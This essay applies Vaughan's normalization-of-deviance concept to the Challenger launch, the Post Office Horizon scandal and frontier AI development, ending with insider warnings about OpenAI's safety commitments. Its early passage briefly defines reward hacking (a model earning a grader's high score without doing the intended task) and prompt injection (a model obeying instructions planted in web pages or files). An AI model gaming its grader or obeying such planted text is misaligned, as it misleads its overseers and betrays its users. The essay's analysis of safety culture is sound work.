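# Normalization of deviance in frontier AI development: the comparison with the Post Office Horizon scandal

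## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how the US space agency NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 with rocket seals that had a long record of damage. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Other writers have since applied the concept to other industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI laboratories.

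For years the British Post Office treated false shortfalls in its branch accounts, produced by its Horizon computer system, as ordinary debts of the people who ran the branches. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now sell models with three known flaws. Hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or has no source. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score from a model's grader without doing what the task's designers intended. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model treats as an instruction although its user never gave it. Whether developers and users have normalized these flaws, as the Post Office normalized its shortfalls, depends on the definition of the term, which Vaughan uses more narrowly than "getting used to a problem".

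### The O-ring cycle

The space shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, each with a steel case that workers stacked from segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident established that Challenger's seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. The original standard was what NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected, which was that hot gas would not touch the rings.

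Engineers and managers "normalized" a problem, writes Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, when they first took it for a signal of danger and then, after consideration, officially reinterpreted it as acceptable. In her book this happens in five steps, which repeat. The months after flight 41-B, in February 1984, contain one complete turn, and the Presidential Commission reconstructed the paperwork:

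1. *A sign of danger.* Inspectors found heat damage to the primary O-rings in two joints.
2. *An official acknowledgement.* Thiokol filed a problem report, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, entered the erosion in its tracking system.
3. *A review.* Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still held pressure.
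4. *An official acceptance.* Marshall recorded that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches", and headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.
5. *Another flight.* The shuttle flew in April 1984 and came back, again with an eroded ring.

From then on, clearing a flight meant showing that damage to the rings would stay within what the last review had accepted, where before it had meant showing that the rings would not be damaged. Flights continued while engineers kept looking for a permanent fix.

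Vaughan regards the first acceptance as the critical one because it set the precedent for the rest. In the documents, it looks even more casual than her cycle suggests. Erosion of 0.053 inch appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and was the deepest ever found on a primary ring in a joint between booster segments. Nobody raised it at any level of the Flight Readiness Review, the chain of meetings that cleared the following flight, and the formal limit came more than two years later.

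The damage grew worse in 1985. In January a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past primary rings, and for the first time heat affected a secondary ring. Thiokol noted that cold had made this more likely, wrote "accept risk", and judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". In June, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring had eroded by 0.032 inch but had held.

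Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal requirement that a problem be resolved, or explained away with sufficient reason, before the next launch. He then waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. He reasoned that a leak check at too low a pressure had let a faulty ring through, and that a higher pressure would catch the next one. But NASA and Thiokol both knew that higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As the leak-check pressure for the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. According to Vaughan, the engineers took this calmly because they had predicted the erosion and preferred it to a badly seated ring. They had come to see damage on nearly every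 flight as evidence that they understood the joint.

At the hearings, a member of the Commission suggested to Mulloy that as experience of erosion grew, the amount accepted for flight had grown too, even to the point of accepting a primary ring that did not seal. Mulloy agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation. The Board was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, which foam debris had damaged at launch, and it found that NASA had come to accept foam debris in the same way as O-ring erosion. This is weaker corroboration of Vaughan's account than it looks, because she largely wrote the chapter that draws this parallel, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

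### Mistake or calculation

Vaughan first suspected a simpler explanation, that the managers knew the danger and launched anyway to keep the schedule. She chose NASA because it "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but changed her mind after reading the records in the National Archives. Sociologists call her original explanation the amoral calculator model: decision-makers break a safety rule when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the official verdict in similar terms: managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

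Several things in those records did not fit an explanation based on misconduct. The Thiokol engineers who protested on the eve of the launch had assessed the boosters in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying. The popular story that NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a link-up with President Reagan's State of the Union address was wrong, because NASA allowed no outside communication with a crew in the first 48 hours of a flight. A manager who privately thought the morning too cold could have used the afternoon launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, though this argument is weaker than the others because Thiokol's engineers wanted at least 53°F. Vaughan concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct", and that the people who made it were conforming to the rules and culture of their workplace.

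Her claim that managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule" is hard to reconcile with the Presidential Commission's record. NASA's procedures required Marshall to take launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that it had not done so. A month before the disaster, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it." Some people did see the danger plainly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in July 1985 that a failure in the joints between segments could cost lives.

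None of this shows a manager trading seven lives for a launch date, as the calculator model requires, but it does show that normalization can occur alongside broken rules and clear private warnings. Vaughan rejects the model only for this case. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she grants that many decisions to break rules may well fit it, and complains that researchers have gathered little data on how people make such decisions. An organizational explanation also doesn't excuse anyone, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board insisted that individuals remain accountable.

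### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Vaughan argues that capable engineers kept accepting more risk partly because of production pressure, not because they were calculating. Production pressure comes from schedules, money or rivals, and it makes safety checks look like obstacles. NASA had pitched the shuttle to Congress as a programme that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, so funding depended on frequent launches. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", and from then on, Vaughan writes, developmental testing became impossible. As long as the data supported a launch, engineers could not delay it to find out why the joint behaved as it did.

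The pressure also affected the engineers who objected to the launch. The night before, Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before crews began fuelling at half past midnight. In the rush, they divided up the charts and never checked them as a set. They recommended against launching below 53°F, but their charts included data on damage at 75°F and suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. NASA's managers demanded quantitative proof, as they always had. Vaughan thinks a hunch should have been enough to stop a launch, though never enough to approve one.

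She uses "structural secrecy" to describe how division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone intending to hide it. In February 1985 the booster project received an 18-page analysis of the O-ring damage, which included cold weather among its concerns. By the time the analysis reached the headquarters review, it had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. John Young, chief of the Astronaut Office, later called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", and the Presidential Commission found that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

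The final teleconference had the same problem on a smaller scale. It linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida who could not see one another. During a private break in Utah, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that the senior Marshall decision-maker was meanwhile listing the people he would have to call to cancel the launch.

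### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, and officials treated each return as evidence that the next launch would be safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000.

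A little arithmetic shows how poorly 24 flights could settle that dispute. If each flight carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*) to the power 24. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest risk that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So a loss rate of up to about 12%, or one flight in every eight or nine, was compatible with a perfect record. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on management's, so both groups should have expected the record they saw. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 at the same confidence, and nearly 300,000 to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000.

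Even the 12% figure is valid only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's last flight did not. Its joints were at about 31°F. By the Commission's count, O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Counting only survivals also ignores the damage itself, which was the most useful evidence. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because one ring had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and had no safety factor.

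### Four questions

People also revise their standards when they learn from experience, often rightly, so a test for normalization has to distinguish drift from sensible revision. The four questions below condense Vaughan's cycle for comparing Horizon and AI, but she did not write them.

1. Was there a prior standard?
2. Did people in the organization notice the departure from it?
3. Did they accept the departure because nothing bad had followed?
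4. Did the accepted level become the new standard?

For the O-rings, the answers are yes, with some doubt about the third. Thiokol based its acceptance on calculations and a laboratory test as well as on safe returns, but the Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

Normalization of deviance requires a prior standard and a departure from it that people noticed. Without a prior standard, a product that has always had a flaw may simply be immature. If nobody noticed the departure, the organization has a detection problem instead.

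The third question needs the most care, because people often accept known risks for good reasons. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to live with a risk, with reasons, limits and conditions for revisiting it. Paperwork alone is weak evidence of it, since even NASA had a document called "The Acceptable Risk Process" in 1981. How people respond when a limit fails matters more. The 0.090-inch limit on ring erosion looked like risk acceptance in 1984, but flights continued after a ring eroded by 0.171 inch in 1985. The answer is also "no" for deliberate concealment, but for a different reason. People who hide a defect still regard it as unacceptable, and hiding it is misconduct.

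If the answer to the fourth question is no, the departure has remained an exception, and the next one still has to meet the original standard. Answering the third and fourth questions takes evidence of what people thought and wrote at the time. For Challenger, investigators had sworn testimony and the internal files. Barkett and colleagues observe that organizations which have not yet had a disaster withhold that kind of record.

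## How the Post Office came to treat Horizon's shortfalls as ordinary

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in about September 1999. ICL Pathway, which later became part of Fujitsu, had started the project in 1996 to pay welfare benefits by card. That scheme collapsed in 1999, with Pathway citing "greater than expected complexity", according to the technical appendix to a High Court judgment (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2019). The Post Office and Pathway then agreed to reuse the project to automate branches.

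Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, soon began to complain of false shortfalls. A shortfall is a gap between the cash a branch should have held according to Horizon and the cash counted there. Some shortfalls were real, but others existed only in Horizon's data, and the Post Office pursued subpostmasters for both. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded in the first volume of its final report that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. The Post Office had held many thousands more responsible for losses that never happened.

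### From software fault to debt

Horizon added up what a branch had taken in, subtracted what it had paid out, and displayed how much cash the branch should have. Staff counted the cash and entered the total. If Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall, but the difference alone could not show which figure was wrong.

A fault at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk shows how Horizon could overstate the cash a branch should hold. The counters in a branch kept copies of one another's records but sometimes stopped exchanging updates. A cash transfer already accepted at one counter could then still appear outstanding at another. If staff accepted a £3,000 transfer a second time, Horizon would record £6,000, and the branch would show a £3,000 shortfall although nobody had taken any money.

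A subpostmaster who rang for help had to get past several layers of support. Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers*, a journalist's account of the former Fujitsu engineer Anne Chambers's evidence to the inquiry, describes how callers had to persuade helpline staff that the error was in the software and not their own. Chambers had written guidance that only genuine software bugs should reach her specialist team. Asked how a caller could know that a baffling error was a bug, she said they should "believe" it to be one after ruling out everything else. But subpostmasters could not see the underlying data, so they had to make their case before anyone ran the checks that might have proved it.

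Even a well-supported complaint could fail. In November 2013 a subpostmaster with three branches reported that one of them kept showing losses, which jumped from £2,000 to £4,000 and once reached £8,000. Post Office trainers visited, saw the error happen and concluded that the subpostmaster was doing nothing wrong. Auditors also visited and agreed. Chambers then examined the system data behind only the most recent discrepancy, did not check whether other branches had reported similar problems, and closed Fujitsu's error log after an hour and 16 minutes. She had not found the cause, but she entered "No fault in product" and gave the cause as "User". She told the inquiry that "something was obviously wrong" at the branch, but that she had seen no evidence of a system error.

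The Post Office used its contract with subpostmasters to treat unexplained losses as debts. The witness statement *Stephen Dilley* sets out the terms that Dilley's client, the Post Office, relied on. A subpostmaster had to make good losses caused by his own "negligence, carelessness or error", and any losses his assistants caused. Read literally, this did not make him liable for a software fault. But once support staff had ruled out the software, the only explanations left were carelessness and theft. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that whenever the Post Office held someone liable under the contract, it asserted that the loss was real and the data wholly reliable. Its evidence for the debt was therefore the same record that the subpostmaster was disputing.

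### Lee Castleton and the £22,963.34

In 2004 Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, begged the Post Office to send someone to find out what was going wrong with his system. According to Post Office Scandal, the Post Office told him that nothing was wrong and that he was liable. When auditors finally came, they calculated the shortfall and suspended him without pay. The Post Office then sued him in the High Court for £22,963.34, and he represented himself over six days in December 2006 and January 2007.

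In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Claimant's note of the trial before HHJ Havery*, the judge, Richard Havery, remarked that the biggest issue seemed to be whether the computer was working properly. Richard Morgan, the Post Office's barrister, replied that this was how Castleton would like to portray the case, and compared Horizon to a calculator.

The law made Castleton's position worse. He was the Post Office's agent, and an agent who disputes accounts he has submitted to his principal must generally show that they are wrong. Castleton's accounts came from Horizon. To discredit them, he needed technical records and expertise that were held by Fujitsu, whose engineer was a witness for the Post Office.

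That engineer, Chambers, testified that she had found no evidence of any problem with the system. Castleton asked her about complaints from another branch, without naming it. She recognized it at once as Callendar Square and agreed that an error in Horizon had caused the trouble there, but said there was no sign of such an error at Marine Drive. Havery (2007), in *Post Office Ltd v Castleton*, called her a "clear, knowledgeable and reliable witness". He held that Horizon "was working properly in all material respects" and that the shortfall was "real, not illusory".

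The judge knew that Horizon had gone wrong elsewhere, but cleared it at Marine Drive because a search had found nothing. How much that proves depends on how likely the search was to find a real fault. Suppose a software fault and a human error were equally likely beforehand, and an engineer's search would find a real fault three times in ten. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a fault only from 50% to about 41%. Nobody at the trial had measured how often such searches found real faults.

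The judgment bankrupted Castleton. Post Office Scandal reports that the Post Office had spent hundreds of thousands of pounds on legal fees, knowing he had no assets to pay with. According to a note written after the ruling, now among the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office had a judgment which "shows there was no problem with the Horizon system" and which it could use against other subpostmasters making similar allegations. Its barrister called this a "slam dunk". The judgment would discourage subpostmasters from fighting, even though a finding of fact about one branch doesn't legally settle what happened at another.

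Morgan also advised that, in later cases, the Post Office should require anyone it suspended or removed to produce a final account. It could then rely on "the reversal of the burden of proof" and would no longer strictly need to call the auditors to prove the loss. This advice appears in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Series of documents and emails following Post Office Limited v Castleton*.

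### The presumption that computers work

A change in the law on criminal evidence also helped the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement because it believed most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by people typing in wrong data. Parliament repealed the section with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

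Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant who disputes this need only produce some evidence that the machine may have failed, and the prosecution must then show that the record is reliable. This can avoid much pointless testimony about speed cameras or cash machines. It was a bad fit for Horizon because the system's errors were often neither obvious nor caused by the user, and the evidence that could rebut the presumption was mostly in Fujitsu's logs.

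The presumption did not require anyone to hide those logs, and prosecutors have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence. The presumption protected Horizon because the Post Office did not disclose known faults, which would have given many defendants the evidence they needed. Restoring the old requirement would therefore not help a defendant whose prosecutor called a confident engineer as a witness and withheld the error records. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption between January and April 2025. The main practical difficulty is that a rule strict enough for a national accounting system could also force prosecutors to prove that every phone that stored a text message was working properly.

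### Who knew, and when

Subpostmasters warned about Horizon before the national rollout. In 1999 about 300 offices were using it in a live trial. The executive council of the National Federation of Subpostmasters discussed those offices' experience in June. Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems* quotes the report of that meeting, which recorded fears for subpostmasters' health and a feeling among some that "a tragedy was not far away". Subpostmasters thought the software was poor and unsuitable for a large network. Seven sheets of their comments went to David Miller, who directed the Horizon programme at the Post Office.

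Miller told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that he had learned of the problem only during the High Court litigation of 2018 and 2019. His claim is more plausible than it sounds, because the complaints of 1999 did not establish that Horizon was creating false losses. An executive could have taken them for early problems with a new system on which people found it hard to balance their accounts. But the inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real".

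Computer Weekly made the complaints public in 2009, when it published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote an internal report defending Horizon's integrity. He told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him for the reasons to be confident in the system. He did not investigate the subpostmasters' cases. He wrote that managers had decided against an independent review because they already believed in Horizon and had considered a review only to reassure other people. He also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that it would have to stop its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system.

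In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. By that autumn the Post Office had stopped prosecuting people on Horizon data. It did not hand Clarke's advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020, when they were appealing.

About 555 claimants meanwhile took the Post Office to the High Court. According to the 2019 judgment (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026), the Post Office maintained in its defence that Horizon was robust and "extremely unlikely to be the cause" of the shortfalls. Mr Justice Fraser compared this position to insisting that the earth is flat. His technical appendix examines 29 alleged bugs, errors and defects, including Callendar Square. He accepted the claimants' main contentions, and the Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million.

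Larger-scale redress came later. The Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act of Parliament, as reported in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

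Volume 1 of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with suffering and compensation, but its introduction also contains findings about what Post Office employees knew. Williams was satisfied that a number of senior and junior employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon was capable of error. He wrote that, for all practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as that version was in use.

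The "or" matters here because someone who should have known may not have noticed anything. Williams used it only for the version that ran until 2010. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry was more definite about the replacement, Horizon Online, and found that a number of employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that it too could show false gains and losses. Williams left the supporting evidence for a later volume, so readers cannot yet tell which employees he meant or what each of them understood.

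### Normalization or concealment

Vaughan's cycle begins with a standard, and the Post Office had one. Its contract made subpostmasters liable for losses that they or their staff had caused, and a prosecutor who relies on a record vouches for its accuracy. From the start, Fujitsu's engineers noticed departures from that standard, and subpostmasters complained about them for years.

It is harder to tell whether the Post Office accepted those departures because nothing bad had followed. Subpostmasters had suffered greatly, but to headquarters a repaid shortfall looked like a debt recovered, and a conviction looked like proof of theft. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts acquitted only about 7.5% of those prosecuted, which must have looked like an excellent record to a manager who already trusted Horizon. But this record was weak evidence that the software worked, much as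 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were sound, because either could occur despite a fault. Courts that presumed the computer was right would convict many people whether or not their losses were real.

The accepted practice became the new standard. After the Castleton judgment, the Post Office had a ruling to cite against anyone who blamed Horizon and a barrister's method for shifting the burden of proof. As late as 2013, a Fujitsu engineer could attribute an unexplained loss to the user after two Post Office teams had seen for themselves that the user was not at fault.

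This fits Vaughan's theory imperfectly, because people at NASA and the Post Office had accepted different things. NASA's engineers had recorded the O-ring erosion and set a limit on it. The Post Office set no tolerable rate of false shortfalls, because its official position was that Horizon did not produce any. It came to treat subpostmasters' guilt as ordinary instead. Fujitsu's support staff were closer to the engineers in Vaughan's account, since they logged bugs and fixed them as ordinary maintenance.

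There is still a serious case that many of Horizon's defenders sincerely believed in it. When Castleton cross-examined Chambers about a branch he did not name, she identified it and conceded that Horizon had been at fault there. Someone bent on hiding Horizon's faults could have claimed not to recognize the branch. The Post Office's lawyers and investigators did not work inside Fujitsu's support system, and callers had to go through several layers of staff to reach an engineer, so what Vaughan calls structural secrecy could have kept many people ignorant without any plot. Even the subpostmasters' federation defended the system. According to Computer Weekly, its general secretary, George Thomson, told MPs in 2015 that the Post Office "has done nothing wrong" on Horizon. The federation has since said that its trust was misplaced.

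Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, similarly says in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that the scandal was "not one event" and that many people made harmful choices over two decades. This may well be true, though an organization facing a criminal investigation has an interest in spreading responsibility.

The evidence of concealment is also strong. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* summarizes testimony that prosecution witnesses changed their statements at the Post Office's prompting, and that lawyers hid evidence because it would have made prosecutions unsafe. People who do this know that a court would take the defect seriously, so they have not normalized it. "Maintained the fiction" also suggests that somebody knew the truth, although Williams applied it to the Post Office as an institution, not to any named person.

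Ismay's report is hard to interpret because it supports both readings. Managers who had already made up their minds about Horizon would see little use in a review. They would also have seen that a review could halt their prosecutions, which was a reason to avoid one whatever they believed about Horizon. Avoiding a review for fear of its result falls somewhere between honest error and a cover-up, and neither Vaughan's theory nor the amoral calculator model describes it well.

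It is likely that some people at the Post Office came to treat the shortfalls as normal while others committed misconduct, and that the balance changed over time. Normalization plausibly explains how the support desks and many managers acted in the early 2000s. It is a much less plausible explanation for anyone who read Clarke's advice in July 2013 and went on defending the old convictions. As with Challenger, misconduct by some people does not rule out normalization among others, but normalization is too simple an explanation for the whole organization over two decades.

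The inquiry has not yet published the volumes that could test this. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams says he will publish the remaining five together because those on events before the 2019 litigation are "inextricably linked". The inquiry must first give everyone it criticizes a chance to respond. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing the BBC, reports that publication is expected in early 2027.

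The police have not yet sent prosecutors any files for a charging decision. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that in late November 2026 investigators were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 persons of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Commander Stephen Clayman, who leads the investigation, had earlier said that he would need 210 investigators, rather than the 135 he had, to have the files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

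## Who warned in 2024 and 2025 that AI was repeating the pattern

In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama that brought the subpostmasters' story to a mass audience. British politicians were promoting AI for public services at the time, and several writers warned that it would produce similar scandals. They worried mostly about institutions that trust computer output. Over the next two years, former employees accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety, while a spacecraft engineer and a computer security specialist compared AI development with the Challenger disaster. Normalization of deviance requires that someone has lowered a standard, and few of these critics identified one.

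### Lessons from Horizon

In *What does the Post Office scandal teach us about data and AI*, an article of 17 January 2024 for the campaign group Connected by Data, Jeni Tennison argued that no institution should assume a computer's output is completely reliable. She thought AI even more prone to error than older software. Programmers can at least inspect code that people wrote, but machine-learning systems are more opaque. They can also pass laboratory tests and then fail in use, and chatbots can produce false but persuasive text.

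She recommends that an office presume a person flagged by a computer is innocent, and that it publish complaints about the system or release them on request. The Post Office had repeatedly told subpostmasters that nobody else was having their problems, which a public list of complaints would have quickly disproved.

In *AI will create a thousand Post Office scandals*, an article for Computer Weekly, Dan McQuillan argued that Horizon's bugs came from shoddy testing, whereas AI's errors are "foundational". The operations that let a model answer questions also make it hallucinate, because developers optimize it for plausible output rather than facts. He concluded that governments should keep AI out of any decision, however modest, that might affect people's lives, and he expected little from the audits in the European Union's AI Act.

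That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. An office can use a fallible system safely if someone checks the output and people can easily appeal, which is roughly what Tennison proposed. McQuillan is more convincing about bureaucracies. Dutch officials using an algorithm falsely accused tens of thousands of families of child benefit fraud, and the Australian government wrongly pursued about 400,000 welfare recipients under its Robodebt scheme. McQuillan wrote that officials knew Robodebt was flawed and defended it for years. These cases show what governments do with bad output, though neither involved a language model.

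If McQuillan is right that the errors are foundational, they don't fit Vaughan's definition very well. Language models have always hallucinated, so a model that hallucinates today is not a departure from how they used to perform. An office could still lower its own standards by replacing a more reliable procedure with a chatbot, but showing that would need evidence from each office.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, examined tools used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and the Home Office. The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks. Its most senior civil servant had told MPs that he "really hopes" its growing use of machine learning will not repeat the Post Office scandal. The department has admitted that the way it selects claims carries an inherent risk of bias, and that its ability to monitor that bias is "limited"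 because it collects too little data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The charity also criticized a Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages, which flags a disproportionate number of people from Albania, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Greece and Jamaica. Couples cannot find out which factors led the tool to flag them, much as subpostmasters could not see the data behind their shortfalls.

Proving bias would require the tool's error rate for each nationality, not just evidence of uneven flagging. The Department for Work and Pensions example is better evidence, because the department noticed a weakness and kept using the system. The Public Law Project does not show that the department had once required better monitoring and then given it up, so the example answers the second of the four questions but not the first.

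Tennison came closer to identifying a lowered standard, though it was a legal one. Data protection law encouraged organizations to consult affected people early. It also required those relying on their own "legitimate interests" to consider whether they needed the data and how using it would affect people. A government bill then before Parliament would have removed the first safeguard and let some organizations skip the second. Ministers proposed this openly and Parliament could debate it, whereas normalization happens inside an organization, usually without anyone announcing a change of policy.

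Dan Howl published *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable* in July 2025, the day after the Post Office inquiry released its first volume. He blamed the lack of a real profession in tech. Horizon was an ordinary IT system, he wrote, and the committees and lawyers who approved it either asked too few questions or lacked the authority to speak up. He wanted enforceable codes of conduct, as in law and medicine. Howl is head of policy at BCS, the chartered institute for IT, which has an obvious interest in this remedy.

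He may be right anyway, but his diagnosis differs from Vaughan's. He complained that standards in technology are "optional", whereas NASA had plenty of standards and its engineers kept redefining what met them. His prediction is also hard to test, because "inevitable" gives no date and neither Howl nor McQuillan specified what kind or amount of harm would count as another Horizon.

### Insiders at the laboratories

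The people who left OpenAI knew much more about what a frontier developer had promised and done. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. He resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

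OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Leike's team, according to Lawfare, yet Leike said his researchers had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and his co-head, Ilya Sutskever, left. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member whom OpenAI had fired, said the company broke its computing pledge, according to the blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*.

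A public pledge with a specific number is a good standard to test against, and OpenAI's records would show whether it kept this one. Leike was well placed to know, though he was also a manager complaining about his budget. If OpenAI did break the pledge, that would mainly be evidence of production pressure. It would not show that anyone had come to think less safety research was enough because nothing had gone wrong.

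Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In a statement on 4 June he said he had expected the company to invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but little had changed.

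On this account, OpenAI's effort failed to keep up with the danger but did not fall. That could be just as risky as a decline, but it isn't the process Vaughan described. Kokotajlo also refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, even though he believed he would lose his vested equity by refusing. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about how much safety research is enough.

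On the same day, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies hold information about their systems' risks that outsiders lack, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they cover illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

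- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name but said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The letter helps explain why outsiders might not hear about it if a company lowered a standard, though it is not evidence that any company had. Confidentiality agreements resemble structural secrecy, except that companies write them deliberately.

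Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the last request would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they thought they should. In a reply reproduced in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he warned that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. If so, a rule meant to get safety information out of the company could keep it from the company's own safety staff. Achiam added that lab leaders had always let employees discuss the dangers of AI in public. Six people signed the letter anonymously, which suggests that some employees didn't feel free to do so. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

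The insiders came closest to Vaughan's argument in August 2024. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. The bill would have made developers publish safety protocols and protected employees who report serious risks. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 prematurely in India, "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures", and listed a major security breach at a company that claimed to have strict controls. They argued that these incidents had caused no catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

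The release in India violated a written internal procedure, and no visible disaster followed. Saunders and Kokotajlo also rejected the inference that worried Feynman, that an uneventful past means a safe future. But they did not say what OpenAI did next. The violation was an exception if OpenAI investigated the release and followed its procedures afterwards, but it was the start of normalization if managers cited the release as a reason to skip the next review. Saunders and Kokotajlo were also lobbying for a bill, so their letter presents one side and needs checking against OpenAI's account.

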